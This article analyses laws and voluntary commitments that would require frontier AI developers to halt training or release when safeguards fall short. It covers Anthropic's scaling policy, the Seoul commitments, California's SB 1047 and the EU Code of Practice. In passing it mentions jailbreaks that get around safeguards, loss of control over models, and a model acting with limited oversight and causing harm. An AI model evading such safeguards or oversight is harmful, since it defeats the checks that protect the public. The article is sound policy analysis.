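# Laws that would require frontier AI developers to stop when safeguards are inadequate

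## From voluntary promises to legal duties

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can currently do. Only a few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several of these companies have promised in writing to stop training or releasing a model if it poses severe dangers that their safeguards can't handle, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have since tried to make such promises binding. Where they succeed, the law imposes a safeguard-conditioned halt, which is a duty not to start or continue training, using or releasing a model until specified safeguards are in place.

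Before lawmakers acted, companies had already written safety frameworks, which set out how a developer tests for severe risks, what safeguards it applies and when it will not proceed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### How an if-then commitment works

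Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will stop work unless stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on this principle in September 2023. A year later, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the idea in general terms in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) summarized it as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with deployment delayed if needed.

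For biological weapons, the "if" is a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model that can coach a biology graduate through the steps where he would otherwise fail would cross the threshold, while one that can only recite a virology textbook would presumably fall short of it.

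The "then" is a set of safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. On its policy updates page, Anthropic described four planned layers against misuse in October 2024: access controls suited to the type of user, real-time classifiers (AI models that screen questions and answers), slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around the other layers. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without those layers, so Anthropic planned to require several people to authorize access to the weights, among many other controls.

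The remaining promise is to stop. According to GovAI, the early versions of the policy said Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The promise covers training as well as release because a thief can steal a dangerous model before it is released.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready in time and activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. It was harder to determine whether the models were dangerous enough to require them. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because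 more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Karnofsky's case for this approach was as much political as technical. He argued that people who disagree about whether severe AI risks are close can still agree on what a company should do if those risks arise. A skeptic who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up very little by making the commitment.

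### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, during a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the agreement set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's database copy of the text lists sixteen original signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The British government had added more names by February 2025.

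The key clause commits the companies, "in the most extreme circumstances", to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the British government's statement as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). On paper, this is a complete promise to stop both building and releasing a model when safeguards are inadequate.

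However, each company sets and publishes its own threshold for the level of risk it would consider intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Outsiders also have limited means of checking. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”? (2025)*, a paper on two of the commitments, quotes an exception to the transparency promise for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

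There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

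A company can also change what its policy requires without violating the policy. Anthropic is the best-documented case, mainly because it publishes a log of its changes. It issued nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026.

The early changes were modest. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses in the policy's first year, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. The company judged the added risk minimal, which seems fair for a delay of three days. But part of its remedy was to change the rule to allow six months between evaluations instead of three.

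In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that threat. One can defend each of these changes on its merits, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's agreement to make any of them.

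Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy affirmed the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic made a large change on February 24, 2026, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it no longer promises to keep that commitment regardless of what competitors do. The new policy separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

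Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, as the biology tests show, so crossing one did not persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

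These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious, but it also supports legislation. A law that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of stopping, at least among the companies it covers. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. However, a law would not fix the ambiguity of the tests if it copied the same unmeasurable thresholds.

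Some promises to delay survived in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that probably include automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

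Anthropic no longer promises to halt at the biological weapons threshold in the example above. It says that it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections there, and that it expects, but does not guarantee, to meet its own recommendations for the industry. None of the four revisions from April to July 2026 restored the old pledge. Version 3.1 says that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but does not commit it to doing so.

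Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This partly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but in making the argument he also conceded that the promise had never bound the company in the way many people thought.

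Critics doubt that the new arrangements can replace the old pledge. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the reports he has seen, and finds some of them alarming and rather embarrassing for the companies. But he cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company could not game, or who would decide whether a report is good enough.

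Mowshowitz is just as doubtful about the promise that remains. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, rejected a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. The two men are closer on the need for law, and Mowshowitz quotes with approval Amodei's line that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

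Companies do sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. But companies also set the terms of these voluntary pauses. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

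### Six questions to ask of any halt

Six questions help compare a promise with a statute, or one statute with another: what triggers the halt, what safeguard the developer must have, who decides whether it is adequate, which activity stops, what allows that activity to resume, and what happens after a breach. The table uses these questions to compare Anthropic's policy before and after the change.

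| Question | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold without the matching safeguards | A "highly capable" model, plus either a clear lead or strong evidence that all competitors at that level are well protected |
| Safeguard | The AI Safety Level for that threshold | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protection that matches competitors' |
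| Decider | Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans heavily on risks from other developers |
| Activity stopped | Training and deployment | Development and deployment, "as needed" |
| Condition for resuming | The safeguards are in place | Anthropic can make the argument or has matched its competitors, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
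| Consequence of breach | No legal penalty under the policy | No legal penalty under the policy; staff can report breaches, and an outside reviewer checks procedures about once a year |

The last row still lists no legal penalties, although California now has a law on safety frameworks, SB 53, because Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with that law.

### Which models a law covers

Before any of the six questions arises, legislators have to define which models a law covers. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU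 AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, where the law presumes systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate it before training starts. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Legislators therefore tend to use compute to decide which developers have duties, and make the halt itself depend on a judgment of risk.

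### Three legal designs

The most straightforward design is a statute that forbids developers to train or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of some defined harm. A court can then hold a developer to that standard whatever its own policy says. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took this form, as did a release ban that New York's legislature passed and later removed. The standard is hard for legislators to write because developers themselves cannot agree on a test.

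A legislature can avoid that difficulty by making each company obey its own published framework, as California did in SB 53. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the state penalizes it for departing from them. This suits a field that changes quickly, but the company can still revise its framework. If a law of this kind had applied to Anthropic's RSP, then on February 23, 2026 the state could have enforced the pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Two days later, the RSP no longer contained that pledge.

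The law can also empower a regulator to order a developer to hold back, restrict or withdraw a particular model. Nobody then has to write the full standard in advance, and the company cannot avoid the duty by rewriting its own policy. This works only if the regulator learns of the danger early enough and has the expertise to judge it, because the developer may continue until the order comes. Some federal proposals in the United States follow this design. The EU AI Act combines it with a code of practice under which developers write their own frameworks.

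## California's SB 1047: a direct prohibition, vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on February 7, 2024. The bill would have prohibited a company from using or releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if the company's own safety framework allowed it. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No court ever applied it, so one can judge it only by what its text would have required. The final text, or enrolled version, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

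### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models." Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example falls short of the operations threshold. Doubling its parameters would take it to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and whether the bill covered it would then depend on the cost. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

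The most advanced models then available used roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June hearing analysis. Lawmakers were therefore writing rules for models that, as far as they knew, did not yet exist. Because they could not be sure that 10²⁶ was the right threshold, the bill would have required a state agency to reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

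The bill was concerned with "critical harm". It defined this as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of it (broadly, a copy or modified version) caused or materially enabled the harm:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either conducted them or gave precise instructions for them.
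- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If an attacker used a covered model only to look up a recipe that was already on public websites, the resulting deaths would not count. The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model also had to cause or materially enable the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned defense of the bill, explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's actions.

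### What a developer had to do before training

Before training began, the bill would have required a developer to, among other things, protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources of customers training or running such models.

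The developer also had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. It could choose its own methods, but the protections in the protocol had to meet a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is a legal standard based on what a careful developer would have done in the circumstances. The protocol also had to include a procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the tests had to account for what other people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards.

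The protocol also had to describe the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

SB 1047 would have required developers to follow their own safety protocols. For example, a developer whose protocol said it would stop a training run if the unfinished model could help a biology graduate make a pathogen would have had to do so. The company could still have rewritten the protocol, as Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, provided that it sent the Attorney General an updated copy within 30 days of any material change. These provisions alone would have enforced only the developer's own rules.

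### The ban on use and release

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it.

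The bill would also have directly prohibited a developer from using a covered model, or making it available for commercial or public use, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

This ban would have applied to releasing any model whose remaining risk was unreasonable, regardless of what the developer's protocol said. A company could have completed every test, followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law. The ban named no forbidden capability, so a developer could have lawfully released a model with knowledge of how to make a pathogen if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

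Under SB 1047, the developer would have made the first judgment about whether it could release a model, without needing approval from a state official. If it held a model back, it could have released the model once it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year but could not have blocked a model. If the Attorney General disagreed with the developer, a court would have decided.

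### What the training exemption left permitted

The ban on use did not cover uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" or exclusively related to complying with state or federal law. A developer whose partly trained model failed a biological weapons test could therefore keep training and testing it. The ban did not require the developer to delete the model.

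The exception covered only training and evaluation of the model in question. If engineers used a dangerous model to write the company's software or to do research for its successor, the ban would apply. SB 1047 therefore covered internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Some cases would have been harder to classify. A developer that has a model generate practice problems for its own further training is plainly training that model. If the company also uses those problems to train the next model, it is difficult to say that the first model is being used exclusively for its own training.

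This left a gap, because a model can be stolen before release or behave in unintended ways during a test. SB 1047 addressed these dangers through the duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and the written protocol. It also imposed a general duty to take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk. The Attorney General might have argued that reasonable care sometimes means stopping a training run. But no provision stated this, and a developer could have replied that lawmakers had considered a direct bar on training and removed it.

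### How the drafts moved the halt

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to assess before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

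The bill would have exempted a developer from most of its duties if the developer showed that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. For example, the developer could show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that clearly lacked such capabilities. It would then have had to certify its reasoning to the state under penalty of perjury.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it put the required protections in place. But it had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was a stricter halt than anything in the final bill, since it would have stopped developers from creating a dangerous model in the first place. It was also harder to apply, because the developer had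 to judge a model it had not yet built. The clause covered only the start of training, so it was unclear what a developer had to do if it discovered the danger halfway through.

By April 16, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but had kept the ban on starting dangerous training. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would not be in violation if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This reduced the penalty for an honest mistake and set a clear rule for when to stop and when to resume.

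On June 5, the California Legislature lowered the standard of proof for an exemption. A developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than exclude the possibility. The bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The change made the exemption easier to obtain, and therefore made it easier to avoid the prohibition on starting training, which applied only to models without the exemption.

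Later that month, the bill lost its bar on beginning a training run. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill with its proposed amendments on June 18, it did not list the bar among the duties, and the enrolled text has no such clause. The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, so more models would have had to go through the full process of testing and safeguards.

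Lawmakers broadened the ban on use as they dropped the ban on training. The February draft barred "commercial, public, or widespread use" of a dangerous model, and the committee's June summary described a ban on commercial or public use. A company could have argued that neither version covered a small research team using the model in-house. By the end of August, the ban covered every use except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

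The other large change that summer replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The June version required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the developer needed good grounds for believing that the model would be safe. The August standard concerned the developer's conduct rather than the result. A company that took every sensible precaution but still could not tell whether its model was dangerous would have struggled to meet the June standard but might have met the August one.

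This change weakened the duties on protocols and safeguards more than the ban on use and release. The ban depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed, and the enrolled text did not excuse a developer merely because it had been careful. In practice, though, a judge would probably have looked at much of the same evidence to decide whether the risk was unreasonable and whether the developer had been careful.

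### What a court could weigh and order

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
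- the quality and rigor of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risk of critical harm

The comparison with other developers would have let one company's better safeguards raise the standard for everyone else. It could also have protected a careless company whose competitors were careless too, although a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop or change conduct, without showing that harm had occurred or was imminent. This gave the halt its main legal force, because a judge could block a release before anyone was hurt. The February draft had allowed injunctions and similar preventive orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though it separately let a court order a full shutdown.

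By contrast, fines became harder to impose. The February draft did not require harm for civil penalties. Under the final text, the Attorney General could fine a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says fines are available when a violation causes or materially enables critical harm, but the final text set a much lower threshold.

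The maximum fine was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. A company that expected to earn several billion dollars from a model might have accepted a $10 million fine, so an injunction was probably the greater threat.

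An injunction is useful only if the state learns of the danger in time. SB 1047 required a developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, including its assessment of possible critical harms, within 30 days of first using or releasing a model. Before that, the Attorney General could read the protocol and receive reports of safety incidents, which were due within 72 hours. Employees could also warn the state about a dangerous model, and the bill protected them from retaliation even if their employer had not broken any law.

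### The objection that nobody can prove a model safe

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its opponents included Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".

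This criticism was strongest against the early drafts. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because someone may later find a better way to elicit it. The February text nevertheless asked developers to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had such an ability, even after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to try to prove them wrong.

Lawmakers addressed part of the objection by changing the bill's standard, first to reasonable assurance and then to reasonable care. Supporters argued that the final standard was not new. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls reasonable care "an extremely common legal standard" and points out that negligence law already makes people liable for foreseeable harm they carelessly cause. The Assembly committee added that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures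 developers already claimed to follow.

This is a good defense of the duties on testing and safeguards, but a less convincing defense of the ban. Courts can judge whether a doctor took reasonable care because medicine has a long record of accepted practice. Frontier developers had little such record in 2024, so a company couldn't predict when a judge would call a model's remaining risk unreasonable. The summary defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which would not have helped the company much. This uncertainty might have led a cautious developer to hold back a safe model, and a reckless one could have used it to defend a dangerous release. Any law that depends on whether safeguards are adequate has some version of this problem.

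### The objection about open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. The developer cannot then recall the model or watch how people use it. Critics therefore worried about the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The bill's supporters pointed out that this requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

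Fine-tuning was a harder problem because the developer had to consider the risk from modified versions of its model, and other people could modify an open-weight model however they liked. The bill shifted responsibility to the person doing the fine-tuning only after they had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30 percent of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications.

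The committee illustrated the point with rough figures. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training data. A malicious user could therefore change a model with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to become legally responsible for it.

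The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. The final text also provided that someone fine-tuning a model became a developer only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, which protected small companies and academics but left the original developer responsible for more. The wording was also somewhat confusing. Read literally, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it omitted the cheap modifications that worried the committee. A court could probably still have applied the bill to those modifications by finding that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

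Supporters could also point to the exclusions for publicly available information and for harm that the developer's actions did not materially enable. These would have protected the release of an open-weight model that added little to what an attacker could already do. But they would not have covered a model that could seriously help with a biological weapon and relied on removable safeguards to refuse, so the ban would probably have ruled out publishing that model's weights.

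Critics were therefore right that SB 1047 would have treated open and closed models differently in practice. The difference is reasonable because a company cannot repair a failed safeguard once it has published the model's weights. But it also has a drawback because, as the committee acknowledged, outside experts can examine open models in ways they cannot examine closed ones.

### Regulation by size, and Newsom's veto

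Opponents also said that the bill would burden innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) welcomed the veto, saying that SB 1047 would have put the state's position as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". The Assembly committee had responded to this objection in June, saying that the requirements were not onerous because they applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing. This argument is persuasive about the cost of compliance, since a company that can pay for such a training run can also pay for an auditor, but it does less to address the fear of lawsuits over an uncertain standard.

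In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill's $100 million threshold. He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate AI systems by the cost and amount of computing or by their actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or more so.

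He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He raised no specific objection to the release ban, the standard of reasonable care or the treatment of open-weight models.

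Newsom's central argument is wrong about how the bill worked. SB 1047 used computing power and cost only to decide which developers had duties. For models above those thresholds, the ban depended on the model's actual risk.

Newsom was right that the bill's threshold left a gap. A developer might build a dangerous biology model for $5 million, and no agency could have brought it under the bill, because only the legislature could lower the $100 million minimum. The February draft partly closed this gap by covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, but lawmakers removed that provision in June when they added the cost test. Newsom's criticism therefore applies better to the final bill than to the one Wiener introduced.

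But a gap for small models is a reason to widen a law rather than leave the largest models without one. The false sense of security would matter if covering large models made officials neglect small ones, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would. Covering small models would also have imposed the same duties on smaller companies, adding to the burden that the bill's opponents complained about.

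There is also a positive case for starting with the largest models. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which expected a few actors to have the most advanced systems at first and said these might then spread rapidly. If so, a law aimed at the frontier would address many dangers early, while only a few companies could create them.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is stronger for harms such as hiring discrimination, which depends on someone using an AI system to choose among job applicants. Any customer can ask a general-purpose model for help with a weapon, and the developer may not know who is asking. Newsom had a point that a developer whose large model did only simple tasks would still have needed a protocol and an audit, but the ban would not have restricted that developer if its tests found no serious danger.

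Newsom's demand for evidence is reasonable for setting thresholds, and the bill's annual updates were meant for that purpose. It is much harder to meet as a condition for passing any law, because nobody could study the behavior of models that did not exist. His view that the state should not wait for a catastrophe implies that it must sometimes act on incomplete evidence.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Replying to Newsom line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz observed that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. California later enacted those requirements in SB 53, but without SB 1047's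 ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

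## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: do not proceed if systemic risk is unacceptable

The European Union had already adopted the AI Act, which applies directly in all its member states, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, and it allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to have a model restricted or taken off the market. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The explicit promise to stop when risks are unacceptable is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate document that companies can choose whether to sign.

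### A binding duty and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the companies that develop these models and supply them on the EU market. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these companies must test their models, including through organized attempts to find weaknesses and possible misuse. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties still apply if the model is published under an open license.

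The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models that were already on the market have until 2027 to comply fully.

Article 55 does not specify how low a risk must be. Adding a weak filter to a model that can help make a pathogen reduces the risk, but perhaps not by enough to justify releasing the model. The Code gives companies a procedure for deciding whether the risk is low enough.

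Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code in several rounds. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) mainly simplified the structure and added missing details, with one more round of changes planned. The final version, published on July 10, 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

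Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it has obeyed Article 55, but not its duty to obey. A signatory can point to the Code's measures, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can check its conduct against them. A company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, so it has to persuade officials both that its method is good enough and that it followed the method. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states.

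The Commission also cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in the Code; it must find a breach of the Act. But a company that had ignored its commitments would struggle to argue that it had properly reduced the risk. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments in the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Article 55 still binds Meta if it supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU, but Meta has not made the Code's specific promise to stop.

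### How a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter contains the promise not to proceed if systemic risk is unacceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides this commitment into two measures. Measure 4.1 covers how a company judges whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it must do based on that judgment.

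The company first identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might create.

For each of the four risks, the company then defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in the first tier if it can only explain published research, in the second if it can coach a biology graduate through laboratory steps the graduate would otherwise fail, and in the third if it can help an expert design a new pathogen. For other risks, a company may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

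The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company whose model is in the second tier must therefore already have defined the third. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in March 2025.

The company's safety framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. These requirements make the framework a set of if-then commitments with forecasts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template that companies can adapt, with sections for analyzing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

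The company then sets acceptance criteria, which it uses with the tiers to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. For example, it might accept a model in the second tier only if skilled testers can't get past the model's safeguards within a set number of hours. The company must explain why its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code does not say what level of risk is acceptable, so the effectiveness of this requirement depends largely on how good the explanation is.

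The company must also include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or someone finds a way around the safeguards.

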